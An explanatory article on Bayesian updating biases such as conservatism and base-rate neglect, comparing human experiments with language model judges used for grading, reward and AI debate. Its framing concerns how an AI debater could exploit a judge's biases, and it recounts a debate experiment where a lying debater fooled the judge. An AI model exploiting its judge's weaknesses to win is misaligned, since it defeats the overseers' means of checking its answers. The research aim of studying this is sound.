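# Which human biases in probabilistic reasoning language model judges share, and which a debater could exploit

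## What is a language model judge, and how should it weigh evidence?

A language model judge is a language model that decides which answer or argument is better, or how good one is. Developers use such judges because human experts are slow and expensive, and because no program can check the answers to many questions. A judge seldom has a proof, so it must decide how much weight to give the arguments and quotations for and against a claim, and what it learned about the subject in training. Probability theory gives an exact rule for this, called Bayes' rule. Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared people's judgments with the rule and found that people often adjust too little to new evidence, neglect how common something was to begin with, and favor what they already believe. If language models err in the same directions, an AI debater could learn which errors help it win.

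### Grading answers and supplying rewards

Language model judges are most often used for grading, which *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes as the dominant way of evaluating language models. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), the judge receives one answer, a pair or a longer list, together with criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score, a ranking or a label. How much the judge has to weigh evidence depends on the task. *CompassVerifier* (2025) separates objective judgment, comparing an answer with the known correct one, from subjective judgment of qualities such as usefulness or creativity. A known correct answer leaves little room for the judge's prior opinion to interfere, but close checking can still go wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested whether frontier models could verify fine-grained checklists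 for research and coding tasks, and found substantial noise even in the advanced ones.

The same scores can train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the kind of answer that scored well. A program can score arithmetic or code. For medicine and science, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computed the reward from a judge's marks on a rubric, a checklist specific to the question. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, its best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's single overall rating. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses a similar method, in which the model in training answers without seeing the source document. A judge whose parameters stay fixed then reads the answer beside the document and scores it against weighted criteria.

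A judge's errors do more harm in training than in grading, because the model learns from them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) discuss a model that simulates a human judge. They expect random mistakes to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. Biases are systematic, and a judge that keeps erring in the same direction gives the model in training a consistent pattern to learn.

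### Debate and consultancy

A judge can also decide debates. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the procedure as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Their game has five parts:

1. Two AI systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
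5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each system tries to maximise its chance of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow this single line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, so the judge does not have to survey everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. If both debaters argue well, the result is evidence of which answer the whole tree of possible arguments would support.

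The proposal depends on the premise that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty should be the winning strategy for a system that trains by debating copies of itself.

Most later experiments assign each debater a side. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models in every role. Two debaters argued for opposite answers to a two-choice question, over three rounds by default. A judge model, usually weaker than the debaters, then read the transcript and answered. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human judges and a procedure that shows more of how the judge weighs evidence. The question was about a story that only the debaters could read. The judge first gave a probability for each answer. Both debaters wrote opening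 statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge, the first debater and the second debater took turns. On each turn, the judge gave new probabilities and chose whether to stop or accept a small penalty for another round. The final score was the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus the penalties, so a judge does best by reporting honest beliefs.

Consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced for comparison with debate, uses only one expert, the consultant. A coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer. The judge questions the consultant for as many rounds as seem worthwhile, then decides. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge reads as much per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a single system that may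 be wrong tries to satisfy a rater who cannot check it. Kenton and colleagues ran each question twice, once with the consultant arguing for each answer. They also studied "open" versions of consultancy and debate, in which the consultant or one debater argues for the answer it would choose itself. According to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), both human and model judges have been less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

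### Why the premise depends on the judge

A refutation works only if the judge recognises it as one, so Irving and colleagues treat their premise as an empirical question, and several of their worries concern the judge. Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's reply may depend on facts that both debaters accept but the judge does not. If the judge evaluates arguments by how well they fit its prior beliefs, it will then side with Alice.

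In Irving and colleagues' one experiment, a liar was able to exploit a weakness in the judge. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, which an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing. Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%, from 59.4% with random pixels. The remaining errors were concentrated on 8 and 9, whereas errors with random pixels were spread across the digits. It was particularly easy for the liar to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this largely to the rules, which let debaters reveal only pixels containing ink, so the honest debater could not point to a blank area where an 8 would have ink.

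Debate as designed is also much less suited to probabilistic arguments than to proofs, because a debater can win by exposing one flaw. A proof fails if any step fails, but a case built from many weak pieces of evidence can survive the loss of one. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters attach a level of confidence to each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. They also suggest having one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, which they say works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition. Independent pieces of evidence do combine by addition when the strength of each is expressed as a log likelihood ratio.

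### Bayes' theorem in odds and in log-odds

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false: a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, or simply 3. The prior is the probability before a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after it. Bayes' theorem then reads

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally probable either way and should move nobody. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

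log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

On this scale, each independent piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount, regardless of the judge's starting belief or the order in which the evidence arrives.

The standard example comes from the psychologist Ward Edwards's *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968). Two urns hold millions of poker chips. One urn's chips are 70% red and 30% blue, and the other's are 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. How probable is it that they came from the mostly red urn?

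Each red chip is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red urn as from the mostly blue one, and each blue chip is 3/7 times as probable. Four of the red chips cancel the four blue ones, which leaves a likelihood ratio of (7/3)^4, or 29.6. Since the urns were equally likely at the start, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are also 29.6, a probability of 97%. In natural logarithms, each red chip adds 0.85 and each blue chip subtracts it, for a total of 3.39. Only the surplus of red chips matters, so four red chips out of four would be as strong evidence as eight out of twelve or 52 out of 100.

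Most people intuitively answer roughly 70% or 80%, according to *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, the economist Daniel Benjamin's 2018 review of the experiments. They adjust their estimates in the right direction, but by far too little.

### Two weights that describe the errors

To say how far short, researchers use a generalised form of the theorem that goes back to another economist, David Grether, in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model* (1980):

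posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

The exponent c is the evidence weight and d is the prior weight. On the log scale, each multiplies one term of the sum. Bayes' theorem is the case where both equal 1.

An answer of 75% to Edwards's problem means posterior odds of 3. The prior odds are 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so d has no effect and c must satisfy 29.6^c = 3. That gives c = log 3 / log 29.6, or about 0.32. An answer of 80% gives about 0.41, and an answer of 70% gives exactly 0.25, because 70% would be the correct answer if the surplus were one red chip instead of four. Edwards's rule of thumb was that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should, which corresponds to a c between 0.5 and 0.2.

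A c below 1 means updating too little. Psychologists call this conservatism, and Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, measured it as a smaller change from prior to posterior than Bayes' theorem prescribes. A c above 1 means updating too much, as when someone counts every chip twice. A d below 1 is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something was beforehand. Benjamin observes that a d above 1 is so rare in the data that it has no accepted name.

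The weights describe an answer but not the reasoning behind it. Edwards thought that people judged the evidence from each chip correctly but combined it incorrectly. Someone who misjudged the evidence from every chip could produce the same c.

To see how the two weights interact, suppose the mostly red urn is chosen only 10% of the time, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The same twelve chips should now lead to a 77% probability that the mostly red urn was chosen.

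| Reasoner | c | d | Answer with even priors | Answer with a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 97% | 77% |
| Updates too little | 0.32 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| Updates too much | 1.5 | 1 | 99% | 95% |
| Ignores the base rate | 1 | 0 | 97% | 97% |
| Updates too little and ignores the base rate | 0.32 | 0 | 75% | 75% |

With even priors, a judge that updates too little is less confident than it should be but still picks the same urn. With a lopsided prior, updating too little can reverse the verdict. The evidence here is strong enough to overturn the 10% prior, but a judge with a c of 0.32 still sides with the prior. In the last row, two large errors nearly cancel and the answer lands within two points of the correct one, which makes such errors hard to measure. Benjamin stresses that the two weights matter separately, and that a judge can neglect the base rate and also update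 too little on evidence. Problems with even priors isolate c, because d has no effect there. The judges in Michael and colleagues' story debates started close to even, with opening probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases. A judge of a question about medicine or economics will often start with a firmer opinion.

Calculating c requires a stated probability. A judge that returns only "answer A" gives the same output whether it puts the probability of A at 55% or 97%, so studies of how language models update mostly ask for probabilities, which is a different task from judging.

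Debate also differs from the urn problem because a debater chooses which chips to show, whereas Edwards's chips were drawn at random. A debater arguing that the urn is the mostly red one, if allowed to search through it, can produce eight red chips whichever urn it is, so the likelihood ratio of that display is 1. A judge who treated the chips as random draws would be far too confident, even if the judge's c on Edwards's problem were exactly 1. The judge should update on what the opponent can or cannot produce in reply, but there is seldom a way to compute how large that update should be for a real quotation or rebuttal. Exact values of c and d therefore come from urns and similar tasks, where the experimenter fixed the prior and the likelihoods in advance.

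## When do people update too little, and when too much?

Most of what psychologists know about how people update comes from problems like Edwards's urns, in which participants stated probabilities or guessed which urn the chips came from. The participants didn't judge arguments, so their results are most directly comparable to those of language models asked for probabilities. On average, people give too little weight to both new evidence and prior information. Whether they update too little or too much depends on the problem.

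### What the urn experiments found

Phillips and Edwards (1966) had participants watch chips being drawn from an urn and revise their probability after each draw. Benjamin reports that the evidence weight c was roughly the same whatever mixture of colours had appeared, but was lower when the urns differed more and each chip was therefore stronger evidence. In one experiment, participants were told which urn the chips had come from after each of four sequences of 20 draws. By the last sequence, their answers were closer to the correct ones but still not extreme enough. People also gave less extreme answers when they answered in probabilities, which stop at 0% and 100%, than when they answered in odds, which have no upper limit.

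Benjamin's meta-analysis combines 16 papers in which participants saw a whole sample at once, drawn from one of two urns with mirror-image contents. For evidence that arrived piece by piece, he averages the estimates from papers that fitted Grether's equation.

| How the evidence arrived | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Whole sample at once, with payment for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
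| A single draw | 0.70 | no estimate |
| A single draw, with payment for accuracy | 0.86 | no estimate |
| One piece after another | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The correct answer to Edwards's twelve-chip problem is 97%, but a c of 0.20 would give 66% and a c of 0.38 would give 78%. In experiments that paid for accuracy, c was higher but d was lower, so payment removed neither error. Results also vary widely around the averages. For evidence presented in sequence, estimates from individual papers range from 0.25 to 1.23 for c and from 0.51 to 1.88 for d.

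Part of the spread comes from sample size, because c falls as samples grow. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective probability*, described two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked X and the other with one third. The median participant gave the first deck a probability of 68% for a sample of 4 X's and 2 O's, 70% for 8 and 4, and 70% for 40 and 20. The correct answers are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%, so c is about 0.54, 0.31 and 0.06. Participants seem to have responded to the proportion of X's, which was always two thirds, rather than to the surplus of X's over O's. In most other experiments, the surplus also had some influence.

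The estimates from sequences are hard to compare with the rest, because there an error in using the prior also distorts the use of evidence. Once someone has taken in a first piece of evidence, it belongs to the prior for the second, and a d below 1 shrinks it again. After two pieces,

log posterior odds = c × (second log likelihood ratio) + c × d × (first log likelihood ratio) + d² × (log prior odds)

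Older evidence therefore counts for less than newer evidence, which is one source of human order effects. With the average weights of 0.53 and 0.88, a person who drew four red chips in a row from Edwards's urns would reach 82%, while the correct answer is again 97%. Individuals vary widely around these averages. In several experiments, a third to a half of participants did not change their answer at all after a new signal.

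### Why people move too little

One explanation for the low c is that people misjudge how samples behave. Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards (1968) asked 24 students how probable each possible sample was. For the larger samples, the students spread their probabilities too evenly, giving unlikely samples too much. They updated almost exactly as these mistaken beliefs implied. But this doesn't easily explain why people also update too little on a single draw, since anyone who knows that an urn is 70% red presumably knows that one draw has a 70% chance of being red.

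People may also avoid answers close to certainty. DuCharme (1970) found that answers were nearly correct when the true probability was between about 27% and 73%, and too cautious outside that range. This can't be the whole explanation, because people give different answers to problems with the same correct answer. Benjamin points to four problems with samples of 3, 5, 9 and 17 draws. In each, one outcome appeared three more times than the other, so the correct probability was the same, but people's answers were less extreme for the larger samples. He concludes that both explanations are partly right, as is Edwards's idea that people have difficulty combining evidence.

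Training can stop people from updating too little on one kind of problem without teaching them how much to update in general. Donnell and DuCharme (1975) told participants the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and their underreaction disappeared, mostly within the first ten. But on a new kind of problem, which untrained people tend to get right, the participants updated too much. They had learned to give more extreme answers, which happened to be right for the problems they trained on.

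### Engineers, lawyers and cabs

Base-rate neglect became famous through problems about people and accidents. In *On the psychology of prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave participants a description of Jack, a careful and ambitious man of 45 who takes no interest in politics and enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. One group read that the description had been drawn at random from descriptions of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, while the other read that there were 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both groups estimated the probability that Jack was an engineer.

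Nobody knows exactly how much better the description fits an engineer than a lawyer, but both groups read the same words, so the likelihood ratio cancels when we compare their odds. The odds in the group with more engineers should be (7/3)/(3/7), or about 5.4, times the odds in the other. Across Jack's description and four similar ones, the two groups' answers averaged 55% and 50%. That is an odds ratio of only 1.2, which implies a d of about 0.12.

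Participants who received no description gave the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky then tried a description of a man called Dick that fitted both professions equally well, and the median answer was 50% in both groups, apparently because participants ignored the base rate once they had a description, even a useless one. According to Benjamin, later experiments often reproduced the result for Jack, usually with partial rather than complete neglect, but had mixed results with uninformative descriptions like Dick's. Troutman and Shanteau (1977) found a milder effect using beads drawn from boxes. After seeing two beads, participants gave one box an average probability of 69.9%. When the experimenter asked again without drawing any more beads, the average fell to 66.9%. Asking people to update seems to weaken their prior even when they have received no useful new information.

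The cab problem, also from Kahneman and Tversky, includes all the numbers needed to solve it. In a city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night, and a witness says it was Green. Tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Green?

The prior odds that the cab was Green are 15 to 85. The witness is four times as likely to say "Green" about a Green cab as about a Blue one, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the posterior odds are 60 to 85, a probability of 41%. In *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), Maya Bar-Hillel found that only about 10% of participants came near that answer. The most common answer, given by 36%, was 80%, which is the witness's reliability and ignores the base rate. Other researchers found the same pattern when 99% of the cabs were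 Blue, although the probability of Green given an equally reliable witness is then only about 4%.

Bar-Hillel's explanation was that people rank information by how relevant it seems to the particular case, then neglect all but the most relevant. A statement about this cab seems more relevant than a statistic about all cabs. Results from altered versions of the problem support this explanation. People neglected the base rate far less when they were told that Blue cabs caused 85% of the city's cab accidents. They also largely stopped neglecting it when the witness had only heard an intercom, a device fitted in 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue ones. The likelihood ratio is still 4 in that version, but the evidence is now as general as the base rate.

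### How both weights can be too low

For years psychologists treated base-rate neglect as a refutation of conservatism, because a conservative reasoner stays too close to the prior, whereas the people who answered 80% had ignored it. Kahneman recalled doubting the work on conservatism when he first heard of it, since people commonly jump to conclusions in everyday life.

Benjamin argues that the findings are compatible, since the weights people give to the evidence (c) and to the base rate (d) can both be below 1. If the city had equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, someone with a c of 0.70, his average for single draws, and a d of 0.60 would answer 73% after hearing the witness. The correct answer is 80%, so this person would update too little. If 15% of the cabs were Green, the same person would answer 48% when the correct answer is 41%, and so would update too much. The person underweights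 the witness's statement in both cases, but in the second they also underweight the base rate, and that error is larger.

A low d can even make supporting evidence reduce a belief. *The weighing of evidence and the determinants of confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) gave participants a 90% prior for one of two hypotheses and then a sample of ten signals. Each signal had a 60% chance of pointing to that hypothesis if it was true, and a 40% chance if it was false. When six of the ten signals pointed to it, the median answer was 70%, and when seven did, it was 85%. The correct answers were 95% and 98%. Participants discounted the prior so much that they went above 90% only when at least eight signals supported the hypothesis.

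Base-rate neglect makes people too easily convinced in the cab problem, but it has the opposite effect over a long series of evidence. People never become certain, because they discount what they have already learned each time they update.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

The evidence itself also affects which way people err. Griffin and Tversky proposed that people form an impression from the "strength" of evidence, meaning how striking it is, and then adjust too little for its "weight", meaning how much credence it deserves. (This is different from the evidence weight c.) In a sample of draws, strength is how lopsided the sample is and weight is its size. Correct updating would put a coefficient of 1 on each. Griffin and Tversky report 0.81 for lopsidedness and 0.31 for size, and Benjamin's meta-analysis gives similar figures of 0.85 and 0.41.

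Their participants updated too much on samples of 3 and 5 and too little on samples of 9 or more. Overreaction to small samples is less well established than neglect of sample size. Benjamin notes that this overreaction is unusual in urn experiments, and that a replication by Antoniou and colleagues (2015) found underreaction at every sample size after accounting for participants' attitudes to risk.

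Griffin and Tversky also suggested that people focus on how well the evidence fits the hypothesis they are considering and pay too little attention to how well it fits the alternative. In one experiment, a signal appeared 60% of the time under the main hypothesis and either 25% or 50% of the time under the alternative.

| Times the signal appeared | Median answer, alternative 25% | Correct | Median answer, alternative 50% | Correct |
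|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60% | 95% | 55% | 54% |
| 8 | 70% | 98% | 66% | 64% |
| 9 | 80% | 99.8% | 75% | 72% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 85% | 80% |

People's answers differed by only about five points between the two conditions, although the evidence is far stronger when the alternative is 25%. They updated much too little in that condition and slightly too much in the other.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, built a general account on this kind of insensitivity. In their view, people usually know which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of how far it should move them. Because they are partly aware that the estimate is rough, they pull it toward some intermediate strength. Weak evidence then seems stronger than it is, and strong evidence weaker. On average,

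perceived strength = k × S^β

where S is the true strength, measured as the size of the log likelihood ratio whatever its direction. The exponent β lies between 0 and 1 and describes how well people distinguish strong evidence from weak, and k sets the overall level. Dividing by S gives the evidence weight: c = k × S^(β−1). Since β is below 1, c is high for weak evidence and falls as the evidence gets stronger.

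Augenblick and colleagues ran three experiments with 500 people each to estimate these numbers. In the first, participants saw one card from one of two decks and stated the probability of each deck. The strength of the card varied over 16 levels, from almost uninformative to a likelihood ratio of about 20. The second repeated this with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. In the third, basketball fans estimated how likely a team was to win after a made or missed shot, and the researchers compared their answers with estimates from a calculator based on past games. The strength of the evidence varied with the timing of the shot, because a basket late in the game is much stronger evidence of who will win than an early one.

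| Experiment | k | β | Where overreaction gives way to underreaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card, even priors | 0.88 | 0.76 | Likelihood ratio of about 1.8 |
| One card, varied priors | 0.89 | 0.61 | Likelihood ratio of about 2.1 |
| Basketball | 0.40 | 0.41 | Around the third quarter |

People treat a likelihood ratio of 20 as if it were about 7.6, and a ratio of 1.1 as if it were about 1.16, according to the figures in the first row. The basketball fans gave events in the first quarter about 1.6 times the weight they deserved, and events in the fourth quarter less than two thirds of the weight they deserved.

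These results help explain why earlier researchers found so much conservatism. Augenblick and colleagues checked the 21 papers in Benjamin's survey that used this kind of signal and found that whenever participants received a single signal, its likelihood ratio was at least 1.5. The experiments had therefore left out most of the range in which people overreact. For the stronger signals, the new estimates agree with the old ones.

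The fourth and last setting was markets, specifically sports betting and options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices there imply probabilities, but nobody knows what the correct probabilities were. Augenblick and colleagues therefore used a property of Bayesian beliefs that can be tested without knowing them. A belief p has uncertainty p(1 − p). For a correct reasoner, the sum of squared changes in belief equals the fall in uncertainty on average, because beliefs should move only when there is something to learn. A probability that rises three points and then drops back has moved without reducing uncertainty. In data on about 260,000 sporting events, prices moved too much early in games, when news is weak, and too little toward the end. Option prices moved too much until roughly two weeks before the contracts expired. This evidence is less direct than the experiments, since time remaining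 stands in for the strength of news and a price is not one person's belief, but it suggests that the pattern holds when people have real money at stake.

The pattern also affects which evidence people seek. In an extra part of the card experiment, reported in a 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy signals. Participants bought more weak signals and fewer strong ones than would have earned them the most.

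### Limits of the weak-and-strong pattern

Augenblick and colleagues say that their theory does not cover cases in which people ignore very weak evidence altogether or are unsure which way the evidence points. People who are unsure of the direction will shade their estimates toward no change, which generally produces underreaction. In the cases it does cover, the distortion was larger among participants who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection and among those whose answers were more erratic, which fits the idea that the distortion comes from imprecise estimates. Base-rate neglect played only a small part, with prior weights of 0.94 in the second card experiment and 0.98 in the basketball one.

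Limited attention can make an estimate imprecise. In a version of the model by Augenblick and colleagues, the strength of a signal depends on several equally important components, and a person notices only some of them. The exponent β equals the share noticed, so someone who notices three of four components has a β of 0.75.

*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) extends this idea. In its model, people start from the signal strength they have learned to expect and adjust it only partly, depending on how much attention they pay to each feature of the problem. If they neglect one feature, they show the familiar pattern of overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones. If they neglect several, they can overreact to both, because insensitivity to one feature may make them too sensitive to another. The paper's experiments support the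 model, which also addresses why people mostly underreact when they infer a hidden state, as in urn problems, but mostly overreact when they forecast economic and financial figures, a puzzle set out in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025). A value of c estimated from one kind of task may therefore predict updating poorly in another.

### Would people do better with counts?

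Some psychologists attribute much of the trouble to percentages. *How to improve Bayesian reasoning without instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) recommends natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Stated this way, the cab problem concerns 100 cabs. Fifteen are Green, and the witness would call 12 of those Green. The other 85 are Blue, and the witness would mistakenly call 17 of those Green. So of the 29 cabs the witness would call Green, 12 (41%) are Green. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader doesn't have to remember to apply it.

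If people outside the laboratory usually see counts rather than percentages, experiments with percentages exaggerate how badly they reason. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) accepted that counts reduce many biases, as they had anticipated in 1983, but replied that the biases largely persist. A review by Barbey and Sloman (2007) concluded that counts weaken base-rate neglect but do not eliminate it. The urn experiments also suggest that counts do not remove bias, since people who watch individual chips being drawn still update too little.

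Winkler and Murphy (1973) made a different objection, that draws in the urn problems are independent, whereas real evidence often overlaps. People are right to discount a fifth report that repeats the first four, and they may bring that habit to the urn problems. Benjamin finds this objection hard to assess because nobody has established what real-world evidence typically looks like, and other researchers have assumed the opposite kind of dependence to excuse a different error. The objection has some force for debates, where two quotations may come from the same passage. A judge who gives the second quotation little weight could be updating too little or could have noticed the overlap.

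## How can a model's errors in weighing evidence be measured?

To estimate c and d for a language model, researchers need to know the probability the model assigns to a claim before and after it sees a piece of evidence, and the probability it should assign. There are different ways to measure the probability a model assigns, and they often give different results. The correct probability is easy to compute for problems about urns and cabs, but most arguments require a substitute. The studies in this section asked models for probabilities, predictions or diagnoses, but none had a model judge a debate.

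### Stated percentages and token probabilities

The simplest way to learn a model's belief is to ask for a percentage. This works with any model, including one available only as an online service, and the model can reason at length before it answers.

The other way is to use the probabilities that a language model computes as it writes. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If a question calls for "yes" or "no", a researcher with access to these probabilities can read off the probability of "yes" without the model stating a percentage. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with multiple-choice questions, where the options form a short, fixed list and researchers can compute the probability of each exactly.

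The probabilities read from a model's answer tokens and the ones it states can err in opposite directions. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of questions, one asking whether a label was correct and the other whether it was incorrect. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. When they were read from the first token of the answer, their sum missed 1 by 0.293 on average and was mostly too low. In 196 pairs, the model leaned toward "no" on both questions. When the model stated its probabilities, their sum missed 1 by 0.122 and tended to be too high.

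The form of the evidence can also determine which measure responds to it. In Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Same Answer, Different Future*, models were given evidence about a biased coin and then either predicted the next toss or estimated how many of the next hundred would be heads. After a list of 64 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B's next-toss probabilities followed the proportion of heads with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean following it fully. For the stated estimates of the three smallest models, the slopes were only 0.02 to 0.32. When the prompt reported a source's figure for the probability of heads, Llama's next-toss probabilities barely moved (0.01), while the stated estimates did respond. A researcher using only one of these measures could conclude that a model ignores evidence that strongly affects the other.

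### An exact answer, or the model's own

The firmest benchmark is a problem that specifies everything needed to compute the posterior. Such problems can be more realistic than urns. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built 2,976 in which two sources each issue three reports about a hidden fact. Each report is right 65% of the time, but a source's three reports may share an error, and the prompt says how strongly they are related. The correct discount for overlapping evidence, which is so hard to establish for two quotations from one passage, is then computable. If the prior is 50% and all six reports agree, the answers are:

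| Correlation between reports from one source | Independent reports that a source's three are worth | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 78% |

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly uses a game of twenty questions and an invented protein laboratory.

The second benchmark uses the model's own probability estimates. Suppose a model assigns a claim a prior of 30% and estimates that a certain quotation would turn up 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the model's odds should rise from 3/7 to 9/7, a probability of 56%. If it gives 45% after seeing the quotation, it has multiplied its odds by 1.9 instead of 3, which corresponds to a c of about 0.59 on this benchmark.

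This benchmark works for questions that have no agreed likelihoods, but it tests only whether the model's numbers are consistent with each other. The results also depend on how the researcher collects those numbers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated an experiment on people's judgments about doctors, nurses and gender, and found that the order of the questions substantially changed the posteriors that models reported. Asking each question in a fresh conversation avoids this. Extreme answers also cause problems, because a model that gives the evidence a 0% chance under one hypothesis implies an infinite likelihood ratio.

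Collecting the prior separately also prevents a wrong prior from being mistaken for a wrong update. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models began with biased expectations about coins but then updated them broadly in line with Bayes' theorem. The models would have seemed to mishandle the evidence if the researchers had looked only at their final answers.

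### Estimating c and d by regression

With a set of fully specified problems, the two weights come from a linear regression on the log-odds scale:

log posterior odds = b + c × (log likelihood ratio) + d × (log prior odds) + error

The constant b measures any general lean toward one answer, such as the urn the prompt names first. Suppose a model gives the following answers to four versions of Edwards's urn problem, in which each surplus red chip adds 0.85 to the log likelihood ratio.

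| Prior for the mostly red urn | Surplus of red chips | Correct answer | Model's answer | Model's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 70% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 4 | 97% | 88% | 1.99 |
| 10% | 1 | 21% | 22% | −1.27 |
| 10% | 4 | 77% | 57% | 0.28 |

The first two rows have even priors, so they isolate c. The three extra chips should add 2.54 to the log-odds but add only 1.50, which gives a c of 0.59. The second and fourth rows have the same evidence but different priors. The log prior odds fall by 2.20 and the log-odds of the model's answer fall by 1.71, which gives a d of 0.78. A regression on all four rows gives a c of 0.60 and a d of 0.79, with b close to zero. Judged on the third row alone, the model would look like an almost perfect reasoner, because the two errors cancel there.

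The priors and the evidence have to vary separately. If strong evidence always came with a lopsided prior, the regression couldn't show which of the two the model was underweighting. A single c is also an average over the strengths tested, and in people c falls as the evidence gets stronger. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) estimated both weights for each human participant from only ten tasks per condition, and a model can answer thousands.

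A judge that returns only verdicts reveals less. Leaving b aside, it picks the claim whenever

c × (log likelihood ratio) + d × (log prior odds) > 0

and doubling both weights changes no verdict. Verdicts therefore reveal only the ratio of d to c. A judge with a c of 0.32 and a d of 1 decides every case exactly as one with 0.16 and 0.5 would. Starting from a prior of 10%, either would need a likelihood ratio of about 960 to change sides, whereas a correct judge would need 9. If verdicts vary from one run to the next, a logistic regression can fit them, but both weights come out multiplied by an unknown factor that depends on how noisy the judge is. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) used a related method, a structural logit, on the answers of people and GPT models, with the posteriors they reported as additional data.

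### The coherence coefficient and the information processing gap

Two measures apply the second benchmark to large numbers of questions. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, proposed the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which uses only token probabilities. Their data consist of competing classes, pieces of evidence that might favour one over another, and short conversations that set the scene. For each pair of classes and each piece of evidence, they compute two quantities in separate runs of the model:

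expected update = log [P(evidence | class 1) / P(evidence | class 2)]

observed update = log [P(class 1 | evidence) / P(class 2 | evidence)] − log [P(class 1) / P(class 2)]

The probability of a piece of evidence is the probability that the model would write that text, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates across 6,460 combinations.

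A correlation shows whether larger expected updates go with larger observed ones, but not whether the observed ones are large enough. A model that always updated half as much as it should would still have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of observed on expected updates, which corresponds to c. The slope was lower where the model gave the evidence text a low probability, so a low slope may partly reflect the choice of texts. They caution that the probability of a string of tokens may be a poor proxy for the belief a model would act on.

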